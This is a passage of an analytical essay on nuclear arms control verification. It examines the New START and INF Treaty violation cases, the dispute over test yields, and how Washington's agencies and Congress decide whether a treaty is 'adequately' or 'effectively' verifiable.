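The two sides also disagreed about the effect of smaller arsenals. Administration officials thought that better relations with Russia called for less verification, while DeSutter thought that cheating became more dangerous as numbers fell. Lowenthal had made the same point about deep cuts in 1982, and any given number of hidden warheads is indeed more dangerous when arsenals are smaller. The administration's case depended on Russia having little reason to hide any.

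On 22 December 2010 the Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, six more than the treaty needed. Senators had approved the earlier Moscow Treaty, which had no verification of its own, without a vote against. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation saw this difference as a sign that some Republicans had changed their standards. Party loyalty probably explains part of it, since a Republican president had proposed the Moscow Treaty. But New START also restricted American forces more closely, and by DeSutter's definition a more restrictive treaty needed better verification. In New START's first 11 months, the United States carried out 16 inspections in Russia, and Russia carried out 17 in the United States.

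### The end of New START

Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote in *The Next Era of Nuclear Arms Control* that Russia had "ceased implementing" the treaty in 2023. It expired on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* reports that President Putin had offered to keep to the main limits for another year, but President Trump declined and called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". Unless Russia had also resumed inspections and data exchanges, the United States would have had to verify Russia's compliance mainly with satellites and other technical means, as it had under SALT.

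The next day Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that New START's inspections and data exchanges had contributed to "some level of verification" (*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). He said the United States would seek arrangements that were "verifiable, enforceable" and good for its own and its allies' security. He also quoted Iklé's 1961 argument that the consequences of a violation matter most. Rubio listed three principles for future talks: they must include countries besides Russia, above all China; the United States would not accept terms that harmed it or ignored noncompliance; and it would negotiate from strength.

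DiNanno and Rubio were more definite about punishing violations than about detecting them. Neither defined how large a violation the United States must be able to detect, or how soon. Like Carter in 1979, DiNanno used "verifiable" without a qualifier.

DiNanno called for a new arrangement that took account of all Russian nuclear weapons, including thousands of short-range ones that New START did not cover. A limit on the short-range weapons would be unusually hard to verify because inspectors would have to count warheads in storage, which Rumsfeld had called impossible. Inspectors have experience counting warheads on deployed missiles, but they could not use those counts to work out how many more were in storage.

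With China, the United States would also start without the shared records it built up with Russia. DiNanno complained that China's arsenal was subject to "no limits, no transparency, no declarations, and no controls". American agencies could compare a first Chinese declaration only with their own estimates, the same problem they had with the Soviet count of SS-20s. The size of a significant violation would differ too. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. A hundred hidden warheads would add about a sixth to China's total but only 2 per cent to Russia's.

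Trump met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the three agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that it gave no timetable. Trump said that when he asked China to stop its build-up, China asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that there were still no negotiations with China or Russia. The administration has therefore not yet had to tell the Senate what it means by "verifiable".

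## What the record of violations says about the two standards

Any definition of "verifiable" that the Trump administration adopts will have to address the kinds of cheating that states have tried. Supporters of the two standards disagreed about whether small breaches matter and whether Washington would act on large ones, but both groups counted on detecting large ones in time. The INF Treaty, for which Nitze framed his test, is useful for checking these claims because it stayed in force for 31 years.

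### Careless breaches in the first years

By the end of May 1991 the Soviet Union had eliminated 825 launchers and 1,846 missiles, which could carry 3,154 warheads. Besides the SS-20s, the missiles included 718 SS-12s and 239 SS-23s, both with ranges between 500 and 1,000 kilometres. The United States destroyed 846 missiles.

Hafemeister reprints a list of six Soviet breaches of the INF Treaty from a compliance report that the executive branch sent Congress in March 1993. The Soviet Union had moved missiles around the country on their launchers, which the treaty allowed only at repair and elimination facilities. It had made errors in its 1988 data, failed to announce movements of training launchers, and left two SS-12s at a base at Saryozek after it should have removed them. It had also briefly left some SS-20s and launchers outside the boundaries of two elimination sites. For ten days in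 March 1990, Soviet officials had refused to let American monitors X-ray missiles leaving the Votkinsk factory.

Hafemeister judged that none of the six was militarily significant, and attributed most of them to sloppiness and disagreements about procedure. The details support him. Soviet officials had themselves notified the United States of nearly 200 of the improper journeys, which a government hiding missiles would be unlikely to do. The refusal at Votkinsk was potentially more serious, because the X-rays were meant to stop SS-20s from leaving the plant disguised as SS-25s. But a factory that made dozens of missiles a year could have shipped only a few in ten days.

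The United States raised these problems anyway, some of them in the Special Verification Commission, the joint body the treaty set up for disputes. The Soviet Union changed how it moved missiles, corrected its data and agreed to announce the movements of training launchers. The United States also changed its X-ray procedures to meet Soviet objections. Paula DeSutter recalled at a House Armed Services Committee hearing that Moscow never admitted or apologised for a violation, but did change its behaviour (*INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control*, 2019).

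She inferred from this, as a rule of thumb, that a state that has made a mistake will usually correct it once someone complains, so a refusal suggests that the breach was deliberate. Complaining takes little effort, and the reply is evidence of the other side's intentions, as Milburn and Watman had argued in 1979. This is a better reason to pursue small breaches than the fear that each will lead to a larger one. The early INF breaches don't support that fear. The Soviet Union corrected them and finished destroying its declared missiles on time, and the next serious violation came from a different government more than a decade later.

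### The comparison the Senate did not get

The Senate required the 1993 report as a condition of approving START. Condition Seven directed the president to list the violations of the main arms control treaties, list the actions that complied with them, and compare the military significance of the two. Hafemeister had worked on the condition while on the Foreign Relations Committee's staff, so he had a stake in how the executive branch responded to it.

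He thought it had hardly answered. On the INF Treaty, the report gave about four pages to violations, a fifth of a page to compliance and another fifth to the comparison. It omitted the number of missiles the Soviet Union had destroyed, although the Senate committee had already published the figures. Its whole assessment was one sentence stating that, on balance, the treaty's achievements had strengthened Western security. The executive branch had even dropped the words "Military Significance of Treaty Violations" from the report's title.

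Hafemeister wanted Congress to learn that the Soviet Union had given up more than three times as many warheads as the United States, which gave up 856. He also wanted an estimate of the damage the Soviet warheads could have done to allied targets. That estimate would have been more useful than the ratio, because many of the missiles were not ready for use. By Richter's figures, more than half of the missiles the Soviet Union declared in 1987 were in storage, at factories or otherwise outside the operational force.

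The complaint is fair. Warnke's agency and Nitze both asked whether a breach was large enough to matter, and a list of violations doesn't show that. Six parking and paperwork errors take up more space on a list than one hidden missile force. Warnke's agency had also defended SALT II by comparing it with having no treaty, and such a comparison has to weigh the missiles destroyed under a treaty against the violations.

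### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The same report listed one "probable violation" that is harder to dismiss. Early in 1990 East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, which the United States had not known it had. According to an Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times (1990), American officials asked Soviet officials about the missiles only after an East German news report mentioned them. The Soviet officials replied that they had sent some to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997) puts the total at 72, 24 for each country, and dates the transfers to two years before the treaty was signed.

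Whether this broke the treaty depended on the word "its." Each party had to eliminate all of "its" missiles, and the Soviet Union argued that these belonged to three countries that had never joined the treaty. The United States replied that Moscow had negotiated in bad faith by keeping quiet about them. In September 1991 the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency added a narrower finding that the Soviet Union had probably violated the treaty's elimination rules by failing to destroy the re-entry vehicles that went with the missiles.

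Soviet officials at first said the missiles carried only conventional warheads. DeSutter told the 2019 hearing that the Americans then discovered Moscow had also supplied the connecting sections needed to fit nuclear warheads.

American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements. Hafemeister explains that this was partly because the United States had one of its own, with West Germany, and did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles involved. Henry Hyde, the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, thought the two cases very different. In *The SS-23 Issue* (1990), he pointed out that everyone knew about the West German missiles, and that Soviet officials had complained about them while concealing their own transfers.

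The United States could perhaps miss 72 missiles and still have effective verification by Nitze's definition. NATO had far more nuclear warheads of its own in Europe, and Richter notes that in peacetime Soviet forces kept custody of the nuclear warheads for their allies' missiles. Before the missiles could be used in a nuclear attack, Moscow would have had to bring the warheads forward and either hand them over or send its own troops to take control.

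The case is more damaging to Nitze's argument that training and bases would reveal a hidden force. Three armies had kept SS-23s for about four years, and the United States had, in Hyde's words, "no inkling" of it. American inspectors had worked in two of the three countries in 1988, but they could visit only the sites the Soviet Union had declared.

The Pentagon's estimate had been far too low. Hyde recalled that its 1988 survey of Soviet forces gave Moscow "over 75" SS-23s. The Soviet Union declared 200 at the signing and raised the figure to 239 when the treaty took effect. Counting the transferred missiles, the true total was at least 311. American officials readily accepted a declaration so much higher than their own number. Such a declaration is reassuring, but it may show only that the estimate was poor. In the argument over the SS-20s, by contrast, some American agencies were convinced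 that Moscow had declared too few.

Analysts who had no reason to suspect the transfers overlooked them in all three armies at once. Milburn and Watman's calculation had left out this kind of shared failure.

This suggests that estimates of the chance of detecting cheating are least reliable when nobody has thought of the method used. It does not prove that the United States would have missed several hundred SS-20s inside the Soviet Union, where it was looking for them. Hyde believed, and nothing in the record contradicts him, that Washington would have stayed "totally in the dark" without the political changes in Eastern Europe.

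Moscow faced few consequences for the concealment. Bush (1991), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting the Report on Soviet Noncompliance*, warned that anything less than full compliance with past treaties would affect how his administration judged future ones. But when a senator asked what would happen to the SS-23s, the administration answered that it was not in America's interest to delay START until the missiles were gone.

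Instead, it put pressure on the countries that held the missiles. By 1997 Germany and the Czech Republic had destroyed theirs, but Bulgaria and Slovakia, with fewer than ten each, were still refusing, citing the cost, the environment and their own security. The Arms Control Association reported that the United States had at least secured the destruction of the connecting sections. According to Richter, the last of the allied missiles were gone by 2002.

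### Russia's 9M729 missile

The most serious violation of the INF Treaty began after its inspections had ended. As Brookings' *The INF Treaty, Russian Compliance and the U.S. Policy Response* notes, the treaty permitted inspections for only 13 years after it took effect, until 2001. A few years later, Russia began secretly developing the 9M729, a cruise missile that can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead.

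*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (2018) describes how Russia disguised the tests. The treaty allowed a state to use a fixed launcher on land to test a cruise missile at ranges over 500 kilometres, if it meant to deploy the missile only on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 at well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then at under 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each kind of test could pass as legal, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile, ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

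The dates below come from Coats, DeSutter's testimony and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, which relies on press reports for some of them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | Russia probably begins development |
| Late 2000s | Flight tests begin |
| 2008 | The United States notices activity that raises concerns about compliance |
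| September 2010 | Intelligence officials alert senior Senate staff to a possible problem |
| Late 2011 | The Obama administration begins telling members of Congress |
| May 2013 | The United States raises the matter with Russia |
| July 2014 | The State Department publicly finds Russia in violation |
| 2015 | Russia completes its flight tests |
| December 2016 | Russia deploys the missile |
| October 2018 | President Trump announces that the United States will withdraw |
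| 2 February 2019 | The United States suspends its obligations and gives formal notice |
| 2 August 2019 | The withdrawal takes effect |

Russia has always denied the violation. It acknowledged the missile's existence only after Christopher Ford, then a National Security Council official, named it in a November 2017 speech, described in CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty*. Russian officials then said that the 9M729 could not reach 500 kilometres, and in January 2019 they displayed its canister. American officials stayed away and replied that looking at a parked missile could not show how far it flew.

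Much of the American evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot check it. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, told the 2019 hearing that the United States had watched the missile fly beyond the limit. He added that the allies had fully endorsed the charge only recently, after the United States showed them more sensitive details.

#### Was the violation significant?

American officials disagreed about whether the violation was large enough to meet Nitze's first condition. In December 2014 a Pentagon official, Brian McKeon, said deploying such a missile would threaten the United States and its allies, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Explores INF Responses*. Early in 2017 James Mattis, about to become secretary of defense, agreed that it would be a threat but did not think it would give Russia a "significant military advantage".

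General Paul Selva, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in March 2017 that Russia had deployed the missile to threaten NATO. Four months later, in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of General Paul J. Selva* (2017), he said Russia did "not gain any advantage in Europe", given where the missiles were.

Selva's judgement could not hold for long, because the launchers were mobile and Russia was building more missiles. By February 2019 Vershbow estimated that Russia had deployed 100 or more. SALT II's defenders had been willing to overlook that many, but their treaty allowed thousands of weapons and the INF Treaty allowed none. The best reading is that the violation was minor when Russia began testing and became significant as it deployed more missiles. Under Nitze's definition, an official who waited for a breach to become significant could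 miss the years when it was easiest to reverse.

#### Was it detected in time?

Without inspectors, the United States noticed suspicious activity about eight years before Russia deployed the missile. Representative Michael Turner said at the 2019 hearing that American knowledge of the violation had not necessarily come from the treaty's verification process. The old inspections might not have added much, since an inspector cannot measure a missile's range by looking at it. Monitoring flight tests from a distance was the right method, as it had been under SALT.

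Eight years was enough time to respond, but the United States waited about five years before complaining to Moscow. DeSutter accused the Obama administration of covering up the violation. In its compliance reports for 2010 to 2012, the administration said that no issues "have been raised" under the treaty, which she called technically true but misleading. In her view, the United States missed its chance to press Russia before the Russians spent another three years and more money on the missile.

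At a July 2014 hearing, published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Russian Violations of the INF Treaty* (2015), former assistant secretary of state Stephen Rademaker said he suspected that the violation was inconvenient for an administration that wanted further agreements with Russia. Malcolm Wallop had predicted this kind of behaviour in 1983.

Another, more innocent explanation is that Russia had designed its tests to look legal, so analysts needed several of them before they could make a case. DeSutter herself had heard nothing of an INF violation when she left office in January 2009, so whatever the United States noticed in 2008 was probably still a suspicion. Such caution could explain a delay of a year or two. It is a less convincing reason for saying nothing to Moscow until 2013, since the United States could have asked about the tests before it was ready to accuse Russia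 of a violation.

#### Did the United States deny Russia the benefit?

The July 2014 hearing on Russia's violation of the INF Treaty took its subtitle from Iklé's old question, "After Detection—What?", and the witnesses had no easy answer. Steven Pifer, a former ambassador, warned that leaving the treaty would free Russia to deploy as many missiles as it liked, while the United States had no comparable missile and few allies likely to accept one. He recalled that Reagan had kept observing the ABM Treaty after the United States discovered the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Jim Thomas, of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, wanted the Pentagon to start work on options for new missiles so that it could deploy them quickly if the treaty failed.

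The United States responded slowly. The Obama administration began reviewing its military options in 2014, but the Special Verification Commission did not meet until November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Russia for Banned Missile*. Russia deployed the missile a month later. In December 2017 the Trump administration announced economic measures and research on a U.S. missile. The treaty permitted the research as long as the United States did not test the missile. Ten months later Trump announced the withdrawal, citing China's missiles as well as Russia's.

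Richard Lugar, a former Republican senator who had helped win Senate approval for the INF Treaty, told the 2019 hearing that leaving the treaty gave the United States no new leverage and drew attention away from Russia's violation. DeSutter answered that six years of complaints had achieved nothing, and that other governments would learn from watching Russia go unpunished. Selva had made a similar point in 2017, saying that failing to enforce one treaty "renders all other agreements less compelling".

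Both arguments have merit, because by 2019 the United States had only poor choices left. Staying in the treaty would have restrained the United States alone, and leaving it removed the last legal limit on Russia. In the formula based on Iklé's argument, the chance of detection, d, was close to one. If the penalty, L, was close to zero, cheating was worth about (1 − r)G, so deterrence depended on r, the probability Russia assigned to an effective response. Thomas's proposal to prepare missiles in advance was meant to raise r, much like Congress's conditional battleships in the 1930s.

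### The cases compared

The table adds the two main violations of the Reagan years to the three INF cases.

| Case | Militarily significant? | Detected in time? | Answered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Not while unfinished | Yes | Yes; Moscow agreed to dismantle it after six years of pressure |
| SS-25 missile | Disputed | Yes, during testing | Yes, but Moscow kept the missile |
| Early INF breaches | No | Yes | Yes; Moscow corrected its practices |
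| SS-23s in Eastern Europe | Probably not | No | Weakly, and mainly through the countries that held them |
| 9M729 missile | Disputed at first, more so as deployments grew | Yes, about eight years before deployment | Late; the United States left the treaty and Russia kept the missile |

Detection failed in only one of the five cases, that of the SS-23s, and more inspections of declared Soviet sites would not have found those missiles. In three of the five, the American response left the other side with most of what it had gained or hidden. On this evidence, the critics of adequate verification were right to worry about the response, but a stricter standard of detection would not have solved that problem.

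The table can include only violations that somebody discovered, and the SS-23s were almost left out. Ten known violations could be ten of eleven or ten of twenty, so the known cases cannot show how good American monitoring is. DeSutter warned in 2019 that Russia might well be committing other violations that nobody had yet detected. The official record has also overstated violations. Washington accused Moscow of exceeding a limit on nuclear test yields, then dropped the charge in 1990.

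## Who decides in Washington whether a treaty is verifiable

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In 1987 six American agencies had to judge whether the Soviet Union had probably exceeded that limit. Hafemeister, then the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing, recalls that they split three to three. The State Department, the Department of Energy and the CIA did not believe there had been a probable violation, while the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Office of the Secretary of Defense did. Reagan broke the tie by accusing the Soviet Union of a "likely" violation.

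The agencies were arguing about geology. Seismologists estimate the size of an underground explosion from the strength of its seismic waves, and American analysts had calibrated their method in Nevada. Rock under the Nevada site absorbs more of the energy than rock under the main Soviet site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, so the same bomb gives a stronger signal in Kazakhstan. Analysts have to correct for the difference, which they call the bias. If m is the measured magnitude, Y the yield and B the bias, then:

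m = a + b log₁₀ Y + B

The constants a and b come from the Nevada tests. If b is about 0.75, a typical value, setting B too low by 0.2 multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(0.2/0.75), or about 1.85. A legal 150-kiloton test would then look like an illegal test of nearly 280 kilotons.

Hafemeister writes that the American figure for the bias was much too low in 1987, and that two geophysicists, Jack Evernden and Lynn Sykes, had worked out a better one. In 1988 the two governments let each other's scientists measure a test at close range. The American system, CORRTEX, determined the yield from how fast the shock wave crushed a cable buried near the bomb. The results supported the higher figure, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the charge.

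Hafemeister thinks politics distorted the 1987 decision, because a Soviet violation relieved the pressure on Washington to accept Gorbachev's call for a complete test ban. This is one participant's account, and he worked for a department on the losing side. Institutional interest doesn't explain every vote, since the Department of Energy sided with the CIA even though it ran the American test programme and had as much to lose from a ban as anyone. The agencies disagreed over the same seismic records, which left the choice to a president who had already told Congress of a "pattern" of Soviet violations.

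### From intelligence estimate to presidential decision

The division of labour among these agencies goes back to 1969. According to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official SALT documents, the Nixon administration created a Verification Panel that July to work out whether the United States could monitor Soviet forces under an agreement. In *First Meeting of Verification Committee*, Lynn (1969) proposed to Kissinger that the intelligence agencies first establish what the United States could monitor, now and in future, and how much it could reveal about a violation without exposing its sources. The Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs, the State Department and the arms control agency would then each take a position on whether that was adequate.

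Lynn tied adequacy to "strategic sufficiency", the administration's criteria for how strong American nuclear forces had to be. Any agency using other criteria had to say so. This was a good rule because it would have shown when a dispute over verification was really about how strong American forces should be. The procedure also gave the White House control of the final report, because Lynn was to run the working group that drafted it.

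The Verification Panel met nearly fifty times by October 1972 and became the main forum for the technical side of SALT. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Verification Panel Meeting*, it agreed in 1971 to seek a freeze on both land-based and submarine missiles, and sent Nixon three options. Officials who had met to assess monitoring were now helping to choose the limits. That probably produced limits the United States could check, but it also meant that the same people judged whether the terms they had recommended were verifiable.

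The intelligence agencies did not always agree on the facts. In *SALT Verification Panel Meeting*, Weiss (1973) reported to the acting secretary of state that the CIA expected the new Soviet multiple-warhead missiles to need modified silos. He learned afterwards that the Defense Intelligence Agency did not fully agree, and that Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger was preparing to tell Kissinger of his doubts. Whether the silos needed modifying mattered because satellites could photograph work on a silo but not the missile inside it.

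In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), Sidney Graybeal, a former CIA official who had been the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission, explained that intelligence agencies reported what the Soviet Union was doing, policy officials decided whether it was a violation, and the president decided what to raise with Moscow. He told the senators that "adequate" was a matter of judgement, and that they should ask anyone who used the word what he meant. He thought the answer would depend on the speaker's view of nuclear deterrence, as Krass also argued later.

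He also warned that the CIA had to avoid a reputation for being for or against SALT, or nobody would believe its estimates. In 1988 the Pentagon's leaders reportedly pressured the Defense Intelligence Agency over its SS-20 figures, which shows why he worried. Policy officials who can influence the estimate have in effect decided whether a treaty is verifiable before the question reaches them.

### What the law requires

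Congress first required a formal verifiability assessment in August 1977, in the *Arms Control and Disarmament Act Amendments of 1977*. The act expressed the nonbinding "sense of the Congress" that adequate verification "should be an indispensable part" of any arms control agreement. It also required the director of the arms control agency to report how far the United States could verify each element of a significant proposal "by existing national technical means". Paul Warnke used the same phrase in 1978 when he judged SALT II adequately verifiable. The reporting requirement covered proposals from either side, so Congress could hear of a problem before anyone signed.

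The law also required the director to assume that the other side might use any form of concealment the agreement did not expressly prohibit, and might change its normal practices to make verification harder. For example, if a state had always parked its missile launchers in the open but the treaty did not oblige it to, the director had to assess the treaty as if the launchers might all be under roofs. This gave negotiators a reason to have the treaty expressly prohibit every kind of concealment that worried them.

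This assumption was stricter than the one behind the Senate Intelligence Committee's main ratings of SALT II in 1979, which took existing Soviet practices as given. But the rule is lenient in one respect, because it lets officials assume that the other side will obey a ban on concealment. A government that is hiding missiles has little reason to obey such a ban. The best defence of the rule is that a breach of the ban gives the United States grounds to complain before it has found the missiles.

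Congress had trouble enforcing the duty. The law required reports "on a timely basis" but set no deadline or penalty. According to a newspaper article in the CIA file, Jesse Helms complained during the INF hearings of 1988 that the required report had not arrived. General William Burns, Reagan's nominee to run the arms control agency, agreed that the law called for one and said the agency's staff was working on it. Helms asked the committee's chairman to keep the hearings open until it arrived.

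The U.S. Code's *Verification of compliance* lists the later changes to the provision. Congress rewrote it in 1994 and dropped the statement that adequate verification was indispensable. A 1998 law abolished the arms control agency and, from 1 April 1999, gave the duty to the secretary of state. On 29 November 1999 Congress removed the word "adequately", so the stated purpose of the reports is now to ensure that agreements "can be verified".

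"Adequately" had therefore stayed in the law for 22 years, including the years when the Reagan and Bush administrations were telling the Senate that their treaties met the newer standard of effective verification. Congress never put "effective" in its place. Removing the word did not make the law stricter, because the secretary has only to report "the degree to which" the parts of an agreement can be verified. A secretary who told Congress that a treaty was almost impossible to verify would have met that requirement. The president and the Senate decide whether the degree of verification is good enough.

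The 1999 amendment also gave the chairman and the senior minority member of each chamber's foreign affairs committee the right to demand an assessment of a proposal still under negotiation, which is useful to an opposition party. However, as written, the rule about assuming concealment now covers only agreements that the United States has concluded or brought into force. It no longer covers proposals, when negotiators could still add a ban on concealment.

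Moving the duty to the State Department put negotiation and assessment under one secretary, but the conflict of interest already existed. Warnke ran the arms control agency while leading the SALT II talks. In 2010 Rose Gottemoeller headed the State Department's verification bureau and was also the chief American negotiator of New START. Few people knew those treaties better, but each was assessing a treaty they had negotiated.

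The State Department also writes the yearly noncompliance report. Under the U.S. Code's *Annual report to Congress*, the secretary of state must get the intelligence chief's agreement but only has to consult the secretaries of defense and energy and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Before the 1998 law, the intelligence chief was only one of the officials the arms control agency had to consult. Had the present rules applied in 1987, the State Department and the CIA would have had the strongest say, and both doubted that the Soviet Union had violated the test treaty. But the president submits the report and could still have overruled them.

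Congress has since added ways to bypass a reluctant State Department. A law of December 2014 requires the secretary of defense to notify the president if he sees a threatening foreign activity that may breach a treaty and that the latest report left out. The president must then refer the matter to the secretary of state for a review by all the agencies concerned, and Congress must get the result within 60 days. In December 2017, a year after Russia had deployed the 9M729 missile, Congress gave the director of national intelligence 15 days to report any Russian system he judged inconsistent with the INF Treaty. Both measures address the danger Malcolm Wallop described in 1983, that officials with a stake in an agreement will keep quiet about a breach.

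### New START in 2010

New START shows how the steps fit together, and in what order they really happen.

| Date in 2010 | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 April | Obama and Medvedev sign the treaty |
| 13 May | Obama submits it to the Senate |
| 30 June | The Senate Intelligence Committee receives the intelligence agencies' joint estimate on monitoring |
| 12 July | The State Department completes its verifiability report |
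| 14 July | The Foreign Relations Committee questions intelligence officials and Gottemoeller in secret |
| 16 September | The Foreign Relations Committee approves the treaty |
| 22 December | The Senate consents by 71 votes to 26 |

Obama signed New START and submitted it to the Senate before the intelligence agencies had finished their formal estimate. He surely had their advice during the negotiations, and several American negotiators had been inspectors. But the finished estimate could not have informed his decision to sign, and it served mainly to persuade the Senate.

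The Pentagon judged whether cheating would be militarily significant. Fox News (2015) quotes a letter in which Secretary of Defense Robert Gates wrote that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating" even if it tried. If Russia did exceed the limits, the United States could put its submarines and bombers on higher alert and load them with extra warheads. This is Nitze's test almost word for word, and it names the response. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the commander of American nuclear forces shared Gates's view. The State Department's report similarly concluded that cheating would bring Russia "questionable" benefits and probably "very significant" costs and risks.

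The agreement among these documents is weaker evidence than it appears, because Gates said that his assessment drew on the intelligence estimate, and a mistake in the estimate could have carried over into his letter. The reasoning about significance also made the test easy to pass. According to The Washington Times (2010), the State Department thought that Russian cheating would not matter because American nuclear forces were so large. If that is true of any amount of cheating Russia could plausibly attempt, the United States has little need for inspectors. Gates had written that he expected Russia to comply, but the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee asked the commander of American nuclear forces why the country had spent time and money negotiating a treaty that Russia was expected to break.

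A better reason for the inspections was that the military wanted the information. General Kevin Chilton, the commander, said in testimony printed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The New START Treaty* (2010) that without the treaty "we have to guess" at Russia's forces. The United States might then build too few weapons, which would be dangerous, or too many, which would be expensive. This argument does not depend on whether Russia intended to cheat.

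The Senate looked closely at whether New START was verifiable. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017) reports more than 20 hearings before the vote. In a floor speech, *New START Treaty* (2010), Intelligence Committee chairman Feinstein said that her committee had held a hearing on the intelligence estimate in July and sent the agencies more than 70 written questions. Its staff had also attended more than a dozen meetings and briefings.

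Very little of this was public. The Foreign Relations Committee's report gave about 14 pages to the views of the Armed Services Committee and less than one to those of the Intelligence Committee. Dianne Feinstein put her detailed arguments in a classified letter that other senators could read. Krass had complained in SIPRI's *Verification* that secrecy left the public with "little more than leaks and guesswork". Graybeal argued in 1979 that Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring was one of the best deterrents to cheating. He is right about particular sources and methods, but it is harder to see what Russia would have learned from a general statement of how confident the agencies were about each limit. The Intelligence Committee published such a statement on SALT II.

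On 15 December Feinstein told the Senate that her committee considered the monitoring "adequate." Later in the same speech she said the intelligence agencies could "effectively monitor" Russia under the treaty, and she drew no distinction between the two terms. DeSutter had already concluded that the treaty was not effectively verifiable.

The Senate's influence began well before the vote. In November 2009 Feinstein and Jon Kyl visited the negotiators in Geneva. Feinstein warned both delegations that it would be hard to get 67 senators to vote for a resolution saying the sky is blue. She also told the chief Russian delegate, Anatoly Antonov, that she would have to assure her colleagues on the Senate floor that the monitoring was sufficient.

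Senators are free to disregard a president's finding that a treaty is verifiable. According to the Arms Control Association, Bill Clinton wrote to them in 1997 that the United States had the means to make the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a worldwide ban on nuclear test explosions, "effectively verifiable". The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 in favour and 51 against. The Acronym Institute blames a curtailed debate and party politics, so the vote was not only about verification. Senators did not have to say which of their objections had been decisive.

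### Is the standard only a political settlement?

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that politics is part of verification itself, not an outside distortion of a technical judgement. Deciding whether another state is cooperating is a political problem because states have no reliable authority above them to settle it, so each has to choose how much doubt it will accept. People also use arguments about verification to get the outcome they already want. In her account, governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want the accord and believe that workable checks will not cost too much. Players who do not want the accord make verification harder than it has to be.

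On this view, "adequate" and "effective" mean whatever level of doubt a winning coalition can accept. Gallagher studied the test ban negotiations up to the Reagan administration's announcement that a complete ban was not a priority, even if the United States could verify it satisfactorily. Since the administration would have refused even a verifiable ban, verification cannot have been its reason for refusing. The proposed ban on producing fissile material also fits her account, because the American position on verifying it changed when a new administration took office.

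More recent work points the same way. AMC Insights (2026) scores treaties on the intensity of their verification, giving START 58.69, New START 56.84 and the INF Treaty 53.74, but the Biological Weapons Convention only 18.82. It finds that politics explains the unusual cases better than the danger of the weapons does. The convention's low score is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because biological weapons are very hard to check as well as very dangerous. Laboratories use much of the same equipment for vaccines as for weapons, so inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart even if every government wanted them to try.

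The main reply to Gallagher's argument is that governments can settle only on what their instruments allow. Graybeal traced the choice of launchers, which satellites could count, to about 1966, and said that better monitoring had "made SALT I and SALT II possible". Satellites could not count missiles inside a warehouse, and no coalition in the Senate could have changed that. The test-yield dispute also supports this reply, since Reagan's decision lasted only until scientists had measured an explosion at close range.

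Gallagher leaves room for this, because the players in her account have to believe that verification is workable. Mayhew and colleagues similarly hold that a successful system needs technical experts to establish what is feasible and diplomats to negotiate it. The history of these treaties suggests that some limits can't be verified with the available technology, and that how much uncertainty to tolerate in the rest is a political judgment, as it was in 1992 with the mobile missiles that Russia had in storage.

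Negotiators also have to ask what the other side will accept. New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* describes this as a tension between verifiability and negotiability, and finds no general rule for resolving it. In the case it discusses, North Korea ultimately refused to give up its nuclear weapons on any terms. Gallagher proposed that governments make more verification decisions jointly and design checks that reassure an honest partner as well as deter a dishonest one. She concluded in her 1999 book that the end of the Cold War had not settled how much verification was appropriate.

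### Agreements that are not treaties

The secretary of state must report on any arms control agreement the United States concludes, but only treaties need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. In 1972, for example, Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate but asked both houses of Congress to approve the SALT I Interim Agreement by simple majorities.

In 2015 Congress created a special procedure for the nuclear deal that the United States and five other powers were negotiating with Iran. The deal limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated it as a political commitment that needed no vote in Congress, and many members objected. The Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act, which Obama signed in May, gave Congress 30 days to examine an agreement, or 60 if it arrived during the summer, as this one did. Obama could not lift sanctions that Congress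 had written into law during that time.

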